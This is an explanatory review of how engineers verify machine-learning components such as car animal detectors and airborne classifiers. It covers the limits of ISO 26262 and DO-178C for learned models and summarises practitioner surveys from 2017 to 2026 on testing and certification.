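# Verifying machine-learning components: what practitioner surveys report and which methods have been proposed

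## What it means to verify a component that has learned its behaviour

Verification checks whether a component meets its specification. For ordinary software, colleagues read the code, testers run it, and auditors trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. Cars, aircraft and medical devices now also contain machine-learning components, which have no such lines because they get their behaviour from data. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, define a machine-learning component as a trained model and contrast it with a "programmed component", which a person or a code generator produced in a programming language. Other writers use the terms "intelligent component" or "learning-enabled component". An autonomous component, by contrast, carries out tasks without detailed human direction and may contain no machine learning.

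A specification states what a component must and must not do, precisely enough to be checked. Verification checks the component against that specification. Validation checks that the specification and the finished system serve the real need. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes verification, roughly, as showing that engineers built the system correctly, and validation as showing that they built the right system.

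A product can pass one check and fail the other. In 2017 The Drive reported that Volvo's collision-avoidance software, on trial in Australia, could not cope with kangaroos. The software used the spot where an animal appeared to be standing to estimate its distance, so a kangaroo seemed to move away and then closer as it hopped. Volvo had developed the function in Sweden with moose, which stay on the ground, so the weakness never showed. Software could fully meet a specification written around moose and still be unsuitable for Australia.

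The word "validation" causes confusion between professions because it has two meanings. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that machine-learning engineers use it for the frequent evaluations that help a development team tune its training process, while software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether the system satisfies its users' needs. A model that its developers have "validated" may therefore never have been independently assessed.

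Engineers can verify a learned component by testing or by proof. A test runs the component on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one, so it requires a test oracle, which is whatever determines the correct output. Testing leaves most inputs untried, because a one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, each with 256 possible values. A proof establishes mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, but someone must be able to write the property as a formula, and nobody has a formula for whether a picture contains a moose.

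Verifying an AI component is also different from using AI to verify something else. A language model that writes test cases for a hand-written brake controller is a verification tool, and an engineer can still read both the controller's code and the tests. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a related distinction between the safety of AI and AI for safety. Established practice runs into trouble when the component being verified is itself learned.

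### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Most of the components at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a large arrangement of small arithmetic units, the neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. With a common choice of function, the output is

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

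where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights and b the constant. In a network that handles camera images, the first layer receives pixel values and the last layer produces a score, say 0.93 for "large animal".

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Engineers collect images, people label each one "animal" or "no animal", and a training program runs the images through the network. A cost function L measures how far the scores lie from the labels. For each weight the program calculates how L would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

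w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with η setting the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers can influence the outcome only indirectly, as Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, put it, through the training data, the input features and the layout of the network.

Training produces a table of numbers, called weights. A modern network can have hundreds of millions of them, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018). The network also has short, readable source code, but this consists of loops that multiply and add. The same loops would run a network that reads road signs, because everything specific to animals is in the weights.

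Researchers can partly describe how a trained network works internally. Pei and colleagues describe image networks whose early layers respond to edges and colours and whose later layers respond to noses or wheels. However, such descriptions are made after the fact, and Salay and colleagues warn that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange the internal structure arbitrarily. Good performance also does not show that a network learned the intended distinction. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. In a hand-written program, a reviewer would have noticed a line that tested for snow.

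### An animal detector and its four outcomes

Volvo Cars, for example, sells a camera-based function called Large Animal Detection, which can warn the driver about large animals and assist with braking. *Volvo renforce la sécurité connectée en détectant les gros animaux* (Chamberland, 2026) describes an August 2026 update that adds connected alerts, including alerts about animals, to three models. Volvo Cars warns in a page of its owner's manual, *Detection of obstacles with assistance at risk of collision*, that the camera function may respond late or not at all to animals that are partly hidden, face the car or turn away from it, run, or stand against a background of poor contrast.

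In a simplified animal detector, a neural network gives each road scene a score, and the car warns the driver and brakes when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the detector processes a million scenes, of which 100 contain a large animal. It raises the alarm for 99% of the scenes with a large animal and 0.1% of the scenes without one. These figures are invented, but their proportions matter.

| Scene | Response | Outcome | Consequence | Number of scenes |
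|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Alarm | Correct alarm | The car slows, if the alarm comes early enough | 99 |
| Animal | None | Miss | Possible collision | 1 |
| No animal | Alarm | False alarm | Needless braking, loss of trust | about 1,000 |
| No animal | None | Correct silence | None | about 998,900 |

The detector is right in 99.9% of scenes, but ten out of eleven of its alarms are false. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99% of scenes. A single accuracy figure is therefore nearly useless here, and a specification has to limit misses and false alarms separately.

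Failing to detect a large animal on the road can be fatal. DeGeurin (2026), in *Volvo XC60 crashes into a 793-pound moose dummy*, cites an estimate that one to two million cars a year hit large animals in the United States alone. Moose are the worst case because their long legs put a heavy body at windscreen height. In a Volvo crash test at 43 miles per hour, the moose dummy's legs buckled at the bumper and its torso slid over the bonnet into the windscreen. Deaths in animal collisions rose from 1975 to the mid-2000s and have levelled off over the past decade, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024*.

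A false alarm does less harm than a miss but happens far more often. Braking hard when the road ahead is empty risks a collision from behind, and a driver who has experienced this several times may switch the function off, after which it detects no animals at all. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

The right balance may also differ between conditions. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes stating the required error rates separately for each combination of weather and time of day. In its example, a network that tells pedestrians from vehicles must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, but 85% of each on a fine night. Separating day from night matters a great deal for animals, because a daytime average would hide how well the network detects them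 in the dark. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) notes that deer are most active in darkness, when the collision risk is highest and ordinary cameras fail.

### Where the customary checks fail

Two standards set much of the practice for written code. ISO 26262 governs the functional safety of road vehicles, and its Part 6 covers software. It grades each hazard from A to D by how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm would be, and it requires more rigour at each grade. DO-178C does similar work for aviation software, with levels from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Both rest on the same picture of development: engineers write requirements, refine them into a design, write code from the design, and check every step against the one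 before. (Standards bodies have since started on rules made specifically for learned components.)

Reviewers cannot check a trained neural network the way they check hand-written code. ISO 26262 lists walk-throughs and inspections among its methods for verifying a software unit. If someone had programmed the animal detector by hand, it might contain a rule that an animal has four visible legs, and a reviewer could object that a moose behind a snowbank has none. The trained network contains no such rule. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through Part 6 clause by clause in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* and concluded that both methods depend on a model that people can interpret. Some learned models qualify, such as decision trees, which are chains of explicit yes-or-no questions that a reviewer can read. Neural networks, the models that engineers choose for images, do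 not.

Tracing is also difficult for neural networks. DO-178C requires links in both directions between requirements, code and tests, to ensure that the code implements every requirement and nothing else. If a car is required to brake for a moose standing side-on at 60 metres, the network weights that produce this behaviour also help produce every other behaviour. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, judge it practically impossible to assign the weights to particular functions. They also consider treating the weights as a configuration table, which DO-178C lets developers keep apart from the code. But the developers must then verify all the behaviour that the table produces, which leaves the original problem unsolved for a large network.

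Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code a set of tests has exercised, fails in a less obvious way, because a network passes the check. A hand-written rule, for example, might trigger braking if there is an animal ahead and the speed exceeds 10 km/h.

- Statement coverage requires that the tests run every line. One test, with an animal and a fast car, is enough.
- Branch coverage (DO-178C speaks of decision coverage) requires the rule to come out both true and false, which takes two tests.
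- Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three tests: animal and fast, no animal and fast, animal and slow.

Code coverage is useful because if tests drawn from the requirements leave some code unexercised, either the tests are too few or the code does something nobody required. In a neural network, however, every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single photograph of an empty road could "cover" the animal detector. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the networks they examined, one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage, while fewer than 10% of the neurons gave an output above the chosen threshold. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can meet the coverage objectives of DO-178C for a network, but that the result is not representative of what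 the network does.

Salay and colleagues examined the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a learned component at all. In a later study, Salay and Czarnecki weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, counting 1 for "recommended" and 2 for "highly recommended", and calculated what share of the total weight remains usable. With a specification but no interpretable model, the share is 26% for verification methods and 97% for testing methods. With an interpretable model but no specification, the shares are 50% and 52%.

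These percentages are the researchers' own judgements about the 2011 edition of the standard, and they count entries in tables, some of which matter little (one of the inapplicable techniques is a rule against using a variable name twice). The 97% figure also depends on having a specification, and perception tasks hardly ever have a complete one. Salay and Czarnecki argue that no set of rules fully captures what a pedestrian is, and the same is surely true of a moose. Engineers work from labelled examples instead of rules, and these don't settle the correct output for images that fall between them. The animal detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable interior, so by the same scoring at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain applicable.

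Even the tests that still apply to a trained component fit poorly with ISO 26262. The standard treats every failed test case as serious, on the reasoning that programmers can remove any software error they know about. But a trained network normally makes some errors on the test set, and further training that removes one may introduce another.

### What carries over

The methods that still apply to learned components are mostly those that never depended on a component's internals. Hazard analysis starts from a harmful event, such as a car hitting a moose or braking for no reason in front of a lorry, and works backwards, so it doesn't matter whether a programmer or a training run produced the faulty output. Salay and colleagues find that failure analysis also still applies, since a learned component fails as most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. They add a hazard that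 involves no malfunction, in which a driver comes to rely on the assistance and stops watching the road. In aviation, Bezzecchi and colleagues expect system-level safety assessment to remain largely unchanged.

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a neural network can satisfy every objective in the existing DO-178C standard that applies at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. This is partly because level D does not require structural coverage of code or detailed requirements, which would have to be traced to the network's weights. The FAA has already agreed with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions.

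One level up, verification relies more on the surrounding system. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an airborne network that reads airport signs, developed for level C. Of the 23 objectives analysed, the project met 14 directly. Four others concerned testing the executable code, and the project covered them by testing the network model instead. It justified the remaining five through architectural mitigation, a system design that keeps an error in the network from becoming a dangerous failure.

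Such mitigation usually takes the form of redundancy. Salay and colleagues suggest running two recognisers built from different models and different training data, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of trouble. How much this helps depends on how independent their errors are. If two animal detectors each miss one animal in a hundred, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same animal once in ten thousand cases. But two networks using the same camera will miss the same animals in the dark, and if neither training set contained a kangaroo, both may well report a clear road when one is there. Pairing the ordinary camera with a thermal one therefore works better, at least at night.

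## What engineers in safety-critical industries report

In 2017, the same year Salay and colleagues published their analysis of ISO 26262, a Swedish research project called SMILE asked engineers about the same problem. Its members were the research institute RISE, Volvo Cars, the truck maker AB Volvo and two engineering firms. Borg and colleagues describe the results, which come from six workshops, a questionnaire and a literature review. The answers are more than nine years old, so they show engineers' early views of the problem and are no guide to the methods available today.

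### Workshops and a questionnaire in 2017

The workshops used a camera-based animal detector as their running example. Participants often raised robustness, which the engineering body IEEE defines as the degree to which a component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions, but they usually used the word to mean only "something you can trust". Their practical worries were about training images. A truck's camera can sit higher than a car's, and nobody knew how well images collected from cars would train a detector for trucks, or what mix of real and computer-generated images was best. The group wanted a way to measure how closely a set of training images matches the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

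Participants could not settle whether ISO 26262 lets an engineer treat a network's misclassification as a hardware failure. The standard sets target values for hardware failures but allows no known errors in software, so a detector that misses one moose in a hundred fits the hardware rules much better. Participants also asked what complete test coverage could mean for a network, and some wanted a notation for writing safety requirements precisely enough to check. For the vehicle itself, they favoured a "safety cage", a supervisor that switches to conventional software when the network's inputs look unfamiliar.

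Borg and colleagues collected 49 responses to a short web questionnaire between 1 July and 31 August 2017. They recruited through their project's contacts and LinkedIn groups on safety-critical systems, so the respondents are a convenience sample rather than a random sample of the profession. Thirty-eight of them worked mainly in Europe. Twenty came from the car industry, 14 from aerospace, five each from railways and the process industry, and three from government or the military. None claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Twenty-five knew the basic concepts, 16 could build a model alone or with guidance, and eight knew nothing about it.

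Of the 49 respondents, 29 agreed that their organisation found verifying and validating learned features particularly challenging, 20 of them strongly. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared for a future in which such work is commonplace. Twenty-nine agreed that using machine learning in safety-critical applications would be important to their organisation, and eight disagreed.

Respondents then rated seven challenges, which Borg and colleagues had drawn from the literature, on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

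| Challenge | What it covers | Median rating | Gave no rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Invalid inputs and stressful conditions | 5 | 7 |
| State-space explosion | Far more possible inputs than anyone can test | 4 | 12 |
| Transparency | The opaque inner workings of the model | 4 | 11 |
| Systems engineering | Combining learned and conventional parts | 4 | 8 |
| Requirements specification | Stating what the component should learn to do | 4 | 8 |
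| Test specification | Designing test cases, for instance when outputs vary between runs | 4 | 10 |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs that an attacker has manipulated | 4 | 11 |

Respondents rated robustness the most important challenge by a clear margin, with 29 of the 42 who rated it (69%) calling it extremely important. The other challenges received similar ratings, with adversarial attacks slightly lower. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency and state-space explosion higher (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.54, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly), so a sample with more specialists might have produced a different order.

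Respondents also rated five kinds of remedy and found simulated test cases the most promising, with 18 people calling them "extremely" promising and 12 "moderately" promising. They ranked probabilistic methods, such as confidence intervals and estimates of a model's uncertainty, last, and process guidelines just above them.

The research literature emphasized different methods. Borg and colleagues began with 14 papers and followed citations in both directions until they had 64. Nine propose probabilistic methods, the most common kind of remedy, while five deal with test-case design. The papers' age explains part of the mismatch. Twenty-nine appeared between 2002 and 2007, when probabilistic methods were popular and aerospace researchers were working on neural networks that adapt an aircraft's flight controls. Papers on designing test cases for learned systems appeared only after 2012.

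Borg and colleagues matched each proposed solution to the challenge it addressed and found that transparency had attracted the most proposals. Requirements specification and systems engineering had attracted none, although several of the papers name them as problems and some workshop participants had asked for a way to write requirements. The selection rules may explain part of this gap. The search excluded papers on requirements engineering or software architecture that did not also deal with verification or safety analysis, so it may well have missed relevant work.

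### Autonomous systems in 2019

The next large survey covered spacecraft, aircraft and military systems as well as cars. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports answers collected between 25 April and 20 June 2019 with NASA funding. The researchers wrote to their own contacts, to mailing lists and to more than 300 people who had published papers on autonomy. Of the 129 people who began the 48-question form, 110 qualified because they had worked on an autonomous system or used model-based software engineering, in which developers build a model of the software and often generate code from it. Some of the 110 may therefore never have worked on an autonomous component.

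Space projects account for 40% of respondents, followed by aviation (16%), the military (13%) and cars (9%). Almost half (45%) described software whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous on the DO-178C scale. Respondents could skip questions, and many quit the survey before the end. Only 32 to 41 people answered the questions on verification and certification, so each person accounts for two or three percentage points in those results.

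Eighteen of 32 respondents (56%) had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions of their system. Seven had not, and another seven chose "not applicable". Excluding the last group raises the share to 72%. Ten of 41 respondents (24%) said their system had been certified. When asked which standard applied, they mentioned NASA standards, a security guide and internal standards. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suggest that certification was rare because no standards designed for autonomous components existed at the time.

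Of the 36 people who reported which qualities they had checked, 83% had checked performance, 78% correctness, 61% robustness and 56% safety. Security came last at 11%, but the researchers give 4% in their closing recommendations. Four out of 36 people is 11%, so the lower figure is almost certainly a head count mistaken for a percentage.

The paper reports that simulation-based testing was the most frequent way of checking autonomous components during development, at 20%, followed by unit and integration testing at 19% and manual reviews at 18%. Automated model analysis was the least frequent, at 3%. Respondents could tick several methods, and these percentages must be shares of all the ticks. They cannot be shares of respondents, as the paper describes similar figures elsewhere, because 34 people answered and no whole number of people out of 34 rounds to 20% or 19%.

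For three different counts to round to 20%, 19% and 18% of the same total, there must have been at least 74 ticks, and at least 15 of the 34 respondents must have ticked simulation. So at least 44% of these engineers used simulation, and possibly many more, rather than the fifth that the paper's 20% might suggest. The correction doesn't change the order of the methods, and automated model analysis is still rare, with at most six users.

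The survey's figure for machine learning has the same flaw. Thirty-eight respondents described 58 autonomous components, although the paper's own breakdown adds up to 70 components from 40 people. Rule-based algorithms account for 35%, planning systems for 22%, statistical and filtering methods for 18% and machine learning for 12%. Respondents could again choose several options, and neither 35% nor 18% of 58 is a whole number, which suggests that the percentages are shares of all answers rather than of components. The 12% figure therefore probably understates the share of components with some machine learning in them, though by the same arithmetic the true share was no more than about 36%.

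Most of the components in this survey ran on hand-written rules and algorithms. The greatest difficulties respondents reported were the complexity of the system (a moderate or major difficulty for 67% of components) and uncertainty about its surroundings (57%), both of which also affect hand-written software. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were repeating the survey, partly to find out whether the use of machine learning had changed.

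### Difficulties that predate machine learning

Cyber-physical systems combine software, sensors and moving parts to act in the physical world. Engineers had trouble verifying them even before neural networks were added. In the mid-2010s, Zheng, Julien and colleagues asked how people test and debug these systems in *Perceptions on the State of the Art in Verification and Validation*. Of the 82 researchers they invited, all with experience of real deployments, 25 answered, and ten of those also classed themselves as developers. They then interviewed nine practitioners on four continents, whose projects included a bridge-monitoring system, autonomous vehicles, robots for space exploration and a mechanical pump that supports the heart.

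In the survey, 91.3% of respondents agreed that the state of the art in verification and validation is for engineers to run the system live, watch what it does, adjust it and run it again. The interviewees gave much the same account, and several used the words "trial and error". More than 60% of respondents spent between 30% and 60% of a project's development time on debugging, and over a fifth spent more.

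All but one of the survey's respondents used simulation, and the same number rejected the statement that simulation alone is enough. Interviewees complained that simulators were inaccurate and took too much effort to tune. Opinions were more divided on formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Most respondents had tried them, but the practitioners interviewed generally applied them to small parts of a system because the number of states to check became unmanageable.

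Zheng and colleagues recount a case from the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA. One vehicle had driven more than 300 miles in tests without showing a fault that then nearly caused a collision. An interface limited how fast the steering could move, to protect the steering hardware, so when the path planner produced a sharp turn at higher speed, the vehicle could not follow it. The fault came from the interaction between two parts of the vehicle and would have been just as dangerous if the vehicle had contained no learned components.

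The study also addresses whether verification methods are lacking more directly than most. Asked an open question about unsolved challenges, almost half the respondents named models of the physical world, more than a quarter named scalability, and nearly a quarter named the lack of systematic methods for verification and validation. Respondents gave that last answer unprompted, which makes it stronger evidence than agreement with a ready-made statement. But nearly a quarter of the 25 respondents is about six people, and most of the respondents were researchers, who have a professional interest in unsolved problems.

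Two recent studies from Belgium suggest that testing of conventional systems remains uneven. For *Preliminary Survey on CPS Testing in Various Domains of the Industry* (2025), Nguyen and Devroey spent five months seeking respondents to a 53-question form, approached companies at four industrial forums, and received nine usable responses. Three came from smart manufacturing, three from transport, and one each from process control, robotics and telecommunications. Most of the companies tested individual units, their integration and the complete system. The time available for a testing phase ranged from a day to a year, even within manufacturing. Several respondents did not know which regulations and standards applied to their products, or worked from lists of requirements sent by headquarters.

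Nguyen and Devroey warn against generalising from nine answers. When they were looking for participants, people they met in person were enthusiastic, but the researchers could not get approval from the companies' legal departments. Such secrecy probably affects every survey in the field. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues offer it as a possible reason why so few car engineers answered their survey.

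For *Industrial Survey on Robustness Testing In Cyber Physical Systems*, Ponsard, Chokki and Daune (2026) interviewed ten companies in Wallonia, nearly all small or medium-sized, for about an hour and a half each. All ten accepted the IEEE definition of robustness, which had proved so hard to pin down in the Swedish workshops. For conventional products, they could also specify what robustness required: a degraded mode that keeps essential functions running, a maximum delay, a week of operation without failure. Borg's participants found no comparable requirements for an animal detector at dusk. Machine learning does seem to add its own difficulty here, because "working correctly in poor light" is much harder to quantify than a response time.

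The Walloon companies tested robustness late in development, using general-purpose tools and environments they had built themselves. They struggled most to diagnose failures, especially those that were silent or hard to reproduce. Every company also raised cybersecurity, unprompted, as a major concern. Security had ranked lowest among the challenges in 2017 and among the qualities engineers checked in 2019. The three samples are too different to establish a trend, but Ponsard and colleagues see a similar shift between their interviews and a 2016 Swedish study whose questionnaire they partly reused.

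### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

The newest studies of cars deal with complete driving systems, which now rely heavily on learned components. For the largest study, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues sent 5,200 emails to contributors to relevant software projects. They received 206 responses and kept the 90 that they judged complete and of high quality. Ten responses from a pilot round brought the total to 100. The form had 107 questions, which helps explain why so many people didn't finish it. Fifty-nine per cent of the respondents worked at research institutes, so the survey only partly reflects industry.

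From the answers Liao and colleagues derive seven demands. Four concern testing in general:

- a wider variety of corner cases, meaning rare and awkward situations;
- a closer match between simulation and the road;
- more comprehensive criteria for judging tests;
- effective defences against attacks.

The other three concern newer technology: vehicles that exchange data with each other, the quality of test cases written by language models, and how reliably AI-based testing tools combine text and images.

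Twenty-seven people who had given particularly high or low ratings then answered open questions, such as "Please specify why the current testing approaches cannot meet the testing requirements". This is the most direct question about inadequate methods in these surveys, and it presupposes that the methods are inadequate. Liao and colleagues tailored the questions to each person's earlier ratings, so it may have gone only to people who had already expressed dissatisfaction. The replies can explain why those people were dissatisfied but cannot show how common dissatisfaction is.

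Liao and colleagues distinguish modular driving systems, which have separate parts for perceiving the road, planning a path and controlling the car, from end-to-end systems, which use a single learned model to turn sensor readings directly into driving actions. Engineers can test an animal detector in a modular system by itself and then test whether the planner reacts properly to its output, but an end-to-end system may have no separate detector to test.

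In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) report 12 testing challenges named by 21 practitioners at what they call a leading automotive company. The two that the practitioners ranked as most critical were how to test end-to-end systems and how to tell whether testing is complete. The researchers then looked for solutions in 17 relevant studies. Most of these were about generating critical test scenarios, which bears more on the first challenge than on the second. One company's priorities may not be typical, but the result resembles the 2017 mismatch, when research and practice also favoured different remedies.

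A second team led by Song drew on a wider range of firms for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The team interviewed nine experts from nine companies in six countries for about an hour each. Five of the companies were large vehicle manufacturers. The researchers found seven of the interviewees through their own contacts and none through public calls on social media.

Eight of the nine interviewees described a progression of test environments. The software first runs against a simulated vehicle and road. Engineers then replace simulated parts with real hardware, and later with a real vehicle, before they move to a proving ground and public roads. Each environment reveals things that the others miss. One interviewee said that software simulation alone may be enough to check some functions but cannot expose hardware faults or delays. Another said that a list of objects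 and their positions often represents a scene well enough to test a rule-based system, but that testing a learned system increasingly requires large amounts of realistic data from several kinds of sensor.

Song and colleagues group the reasons for doubting the results into four categories: whether the scenarios are adequate, whether simulation and test conditions match the real ones, how well testers can run tests and observe what happens, and when the evidence is sufficient for release. In 2017, engineers considered simulation the most promising remedy. By 2026 it was routine, and their doubts had shifted to its fidelity and to when to stop testing. Zheng's interviewees had already raised doubts about fidelity for conventional systems. The question of when to stop is more serious for learned components, because engineers can't use code review or structural coverage to support the decision.

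### Robots, aircraft and certification

Outside the car industry, recent studies are smaller or address different questions. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes how engineers tried Surrealist, a program that generates difficult simulated scenarios for robots. Seven of eight said it improved their team's ability to verify the system, and all of them rated it better than manual design for finding hard-to-predict corner cases. These are the opinions of one tool's users, but they fit the preference for simulated test cases that Borg's respondents expressed eight years earlier.

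The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025 about the ethics of AI. About two-thirds rejected at least one of the scenarios put to them, according to Aerospace Testing International, and a strong majority stressed that robust regulation and supervision were needed. Respondents worried about the limits of AI performance, safety, privacy, accountability and the loss of human skills. The survey measures trust, and a pilot may reject an AI co-pilot for reasons that no verification method would address.

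Few railway or medical engineers took part in these studies. The Swedish questionnaire had five railway respondents, a few of Zheng's interviewees worked on medical or assistive devices, and the Walloon sample included a supplier to a healthcare company but no healthcare companies.

People who will have to certify learned components report partly different needs from those who build them. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises two German studies from 2023 and 2024. In one, researchers worked with partners in the car, finance and food industries and interviewed certification experts, employees and developers. Many of the practitioners relied on an assessment catalogue of about 160 pages, which they found too long and better suited to a final inspection than to daily development. They wanted concrete instructions, named tools and, more than new mathematics, someone to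 set clear thresholds for acceptable performance.

The other study consisted of 15 interviews with experts in certification and in explainable AI, meaning techniques for showing why a model produced a given output. The experts had found these techniques useful for spotting errors such as biases in a model. They did not think the techniques could establish whether a model is safe to use, and they doubted this would change soon. The approaches they considered most promising for certification included formal verification methods that give guarantees, including statistical ones, about a model's properties. Borg's respondents, by contrast, had put simulated tests first and probabilistic methods last. The difference may reflect seven years of progress, but it may equally reflect the jobs of the people asked, since test engineers have to find faults before release and certifiers have to sign a statement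 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

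## What teams building machine-learning products and agents report

Most machine-learning components are used outside cars and aircraft, to recommend products, help decide on loans and, more recently, answer customers and write code. The teams that build them rarely need certification and can often fix mistakes after release. Surveys since 2018 suggest that these teams have not found verification much easier, so the difficulty probably isn't mainly due to standards such as ISO 26262 assuming hand-written code.

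### A Japanese questionnaire in 2018

A Japanese study group on machine-learning engineering circulated a web questionnaire in June and July 2018, and Ishikawa and Yoshioka published the results in 2019. Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues (2019) report in *高信頼な機械学習応用システム* (Dependable Machine-Learning Systems) that the group advertised the questionnaire to its own community, on mailing lists for software engineers, AI researchers and data scientists, and on social media, and received 278 valid responses. Manufacturers employed 31% of the respondents, and software companies and information-service companies employed 23% each. A third of respondents worked in research and development, a quarter in software development, and only 2% (five or six people) in quality assurance.

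Respondents judged how far existing practice still worked in each phase of development, choosing from four answers: the usual methods and tools were enough; specialised ones were already usable; the usual thinking applied but the tools were immature; or the usual thinking hardly applied and engineers needed fundamentally different ideas. *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証* (Testing and Verification of Machine-Learning Systems; Ishikawa and Tokumoto, 2019) reports that 40% said the usual thinking hardly applied to testing and quality assurance.

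That is a strong answer, because respondents who only lacked good tools could choose a milder one. But the form explained that "new" ideas could include ones that researchers had already proposed and industry had not yet adopted, so not all of the 40% were asking for inventions. The sample is also probably biased towards this answer, because people who follow a group founded to develop machine-learning engineering are more likely than most to think the field needs its own methods.

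Ishikawa and Yoshioka's questionnaire also offered a list of reasons why machine learning makes engineering difficult. Respondents most often selected imperfection, the lack of a test oracle and uncertainty about how the component will behave, according to *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024). Ishikawa and Yoshioka fixed the list in advance to see the overall trend and did not investigate individual answers in depth.

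Ishikawa and Tokumoto explain how these properties upset ordinary testing. Imperfection affects the contract with the customer. A supplier of conventional software agrees on a specification and has finished when the product meets it. A machine-learning team can't promise a level of accuracy before training the model, and the customer can't easily say what level short of 100% would be satisfactory. Any measured accuracy also holds only for the test data, and the data in operation may look quite different.

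Testers can easily check a conventional program with thousands of random inputs, even without knowing the correct outputs, because a crash reveals a fault. This technique is much less useful for a trained model, which hardly ever crashes. The model returns an answer to every input, so without an oracle, somebody has to find out whether each answer is right.

Uncertain behaviour makes faults hard to trace. A model may reach a respectable accuracy despite a mistake in its training program, so nobody notices the mistake. Testers of conventional software check each small unit separately so that they catch mistakes early and know roughly where to look. Ishikawa and Tokumoto argue that this approach doesn't work for a trained model.

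Respondents also named the qualities that had mattered in their projects. The most common were explainable, convincing outputs (71%) and the ability to handle varied inputs (38%). Safety had mattered to 16% and security to 11%, though more people expected them to matter in future projects (26% and 23%). Respondents to the previous year's Swedish questionnaire had put robustness well ahead of transparency. The products plausibly explain the difference. A person using software to help decide whether to grant credit wants to know the reason for each recommendation, and such software does not have to make a vehicle brake within a second.

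In February 2019 members of the same research programme interviewed two companies that developed machine-learning systems and two that commissioned them. All four judged the quality of data and models case by case, and the researchers saw a need for general criteria. *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* (Wan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) draws on 14 interviews and 342 survey responses from 26 countries. It compares machine-learning projects with other software projects, which few surveys do, and reports significant differences in testing, requirements, design and process.

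### Fifty studies pooled

In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined 50 studies in which researchers interviewed or surveyed practitioners about machine learning. They searched for papers from 2010 to 2022, though most of those they kept had appeared since 2019. They excluded studies of a single team and studies that covered only a model and not the product around it. Forty-three of the papers gave participant numbers, which add up to 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, or 4,758 in total. Some people may have taken part in several studies.

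Nahar and colleagues extracted 520 passages in which practitioners described a difficulty, sorted them into themes and counted how many of the 50 papers mentioned each theme. Several themes concern verification.

| Difficulty | Papers (of 50) | What practitioners described |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model without a specification | 19 | No agreement on how many mistakes, or which kinds, are acceptable |
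| Planning for monitoring and change | 15 | Teams think about it only after launch |
| Assessing fairness, security and safety | 9 | No concrete guidelines; some teams wait for customers to complain |
| Testing the whole system | 8 | Poor error handling in the software around the model |
| Differences between training data and live data | 7 | The model does well in tests and poorly in use |
| Testing in production | 5 | Results depend on users and surroundings and take a long time to collect |

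The lack of specifications ties with complaints about tools and infrastructure as the most common theme. Practitioners accept that no model is always correct, but they struggle to decide what level of performance is acceptable. They also find it hard to choose test data that represents real use, and expensive to label that data. Even before testing, practitioners in 17 papers had difficulty turning a business goal into a measure of model performance. Practitioners in 17 papers, some of them the same ones, also complained of unrealistic expectations, such as customers demanding a system with no false positives.

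Each paper counts once, whether one interviewee raised the problem or all of them did, so a count of 19 papers out of 50 does not mean that 38% of practitioners have the problem. Some of the papers deal only with fairness or software architecture, so their participants may never have had a reason to talk about testing. The counts show that the problem occurs in many settings, but not how common or severe it is.

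Nahar and colleagues expected more complaints about testing the whole system than they found. Some of the pooled studies describe systems that failed even though the model had given the correct result. The researchers suggest that either practitioners don't find such testing difficult or most organisations had not yet got far enough to attempt it. The second explanation seems more likely, because many of the same papers describe teams still struggling to turn an experimental model into a product.

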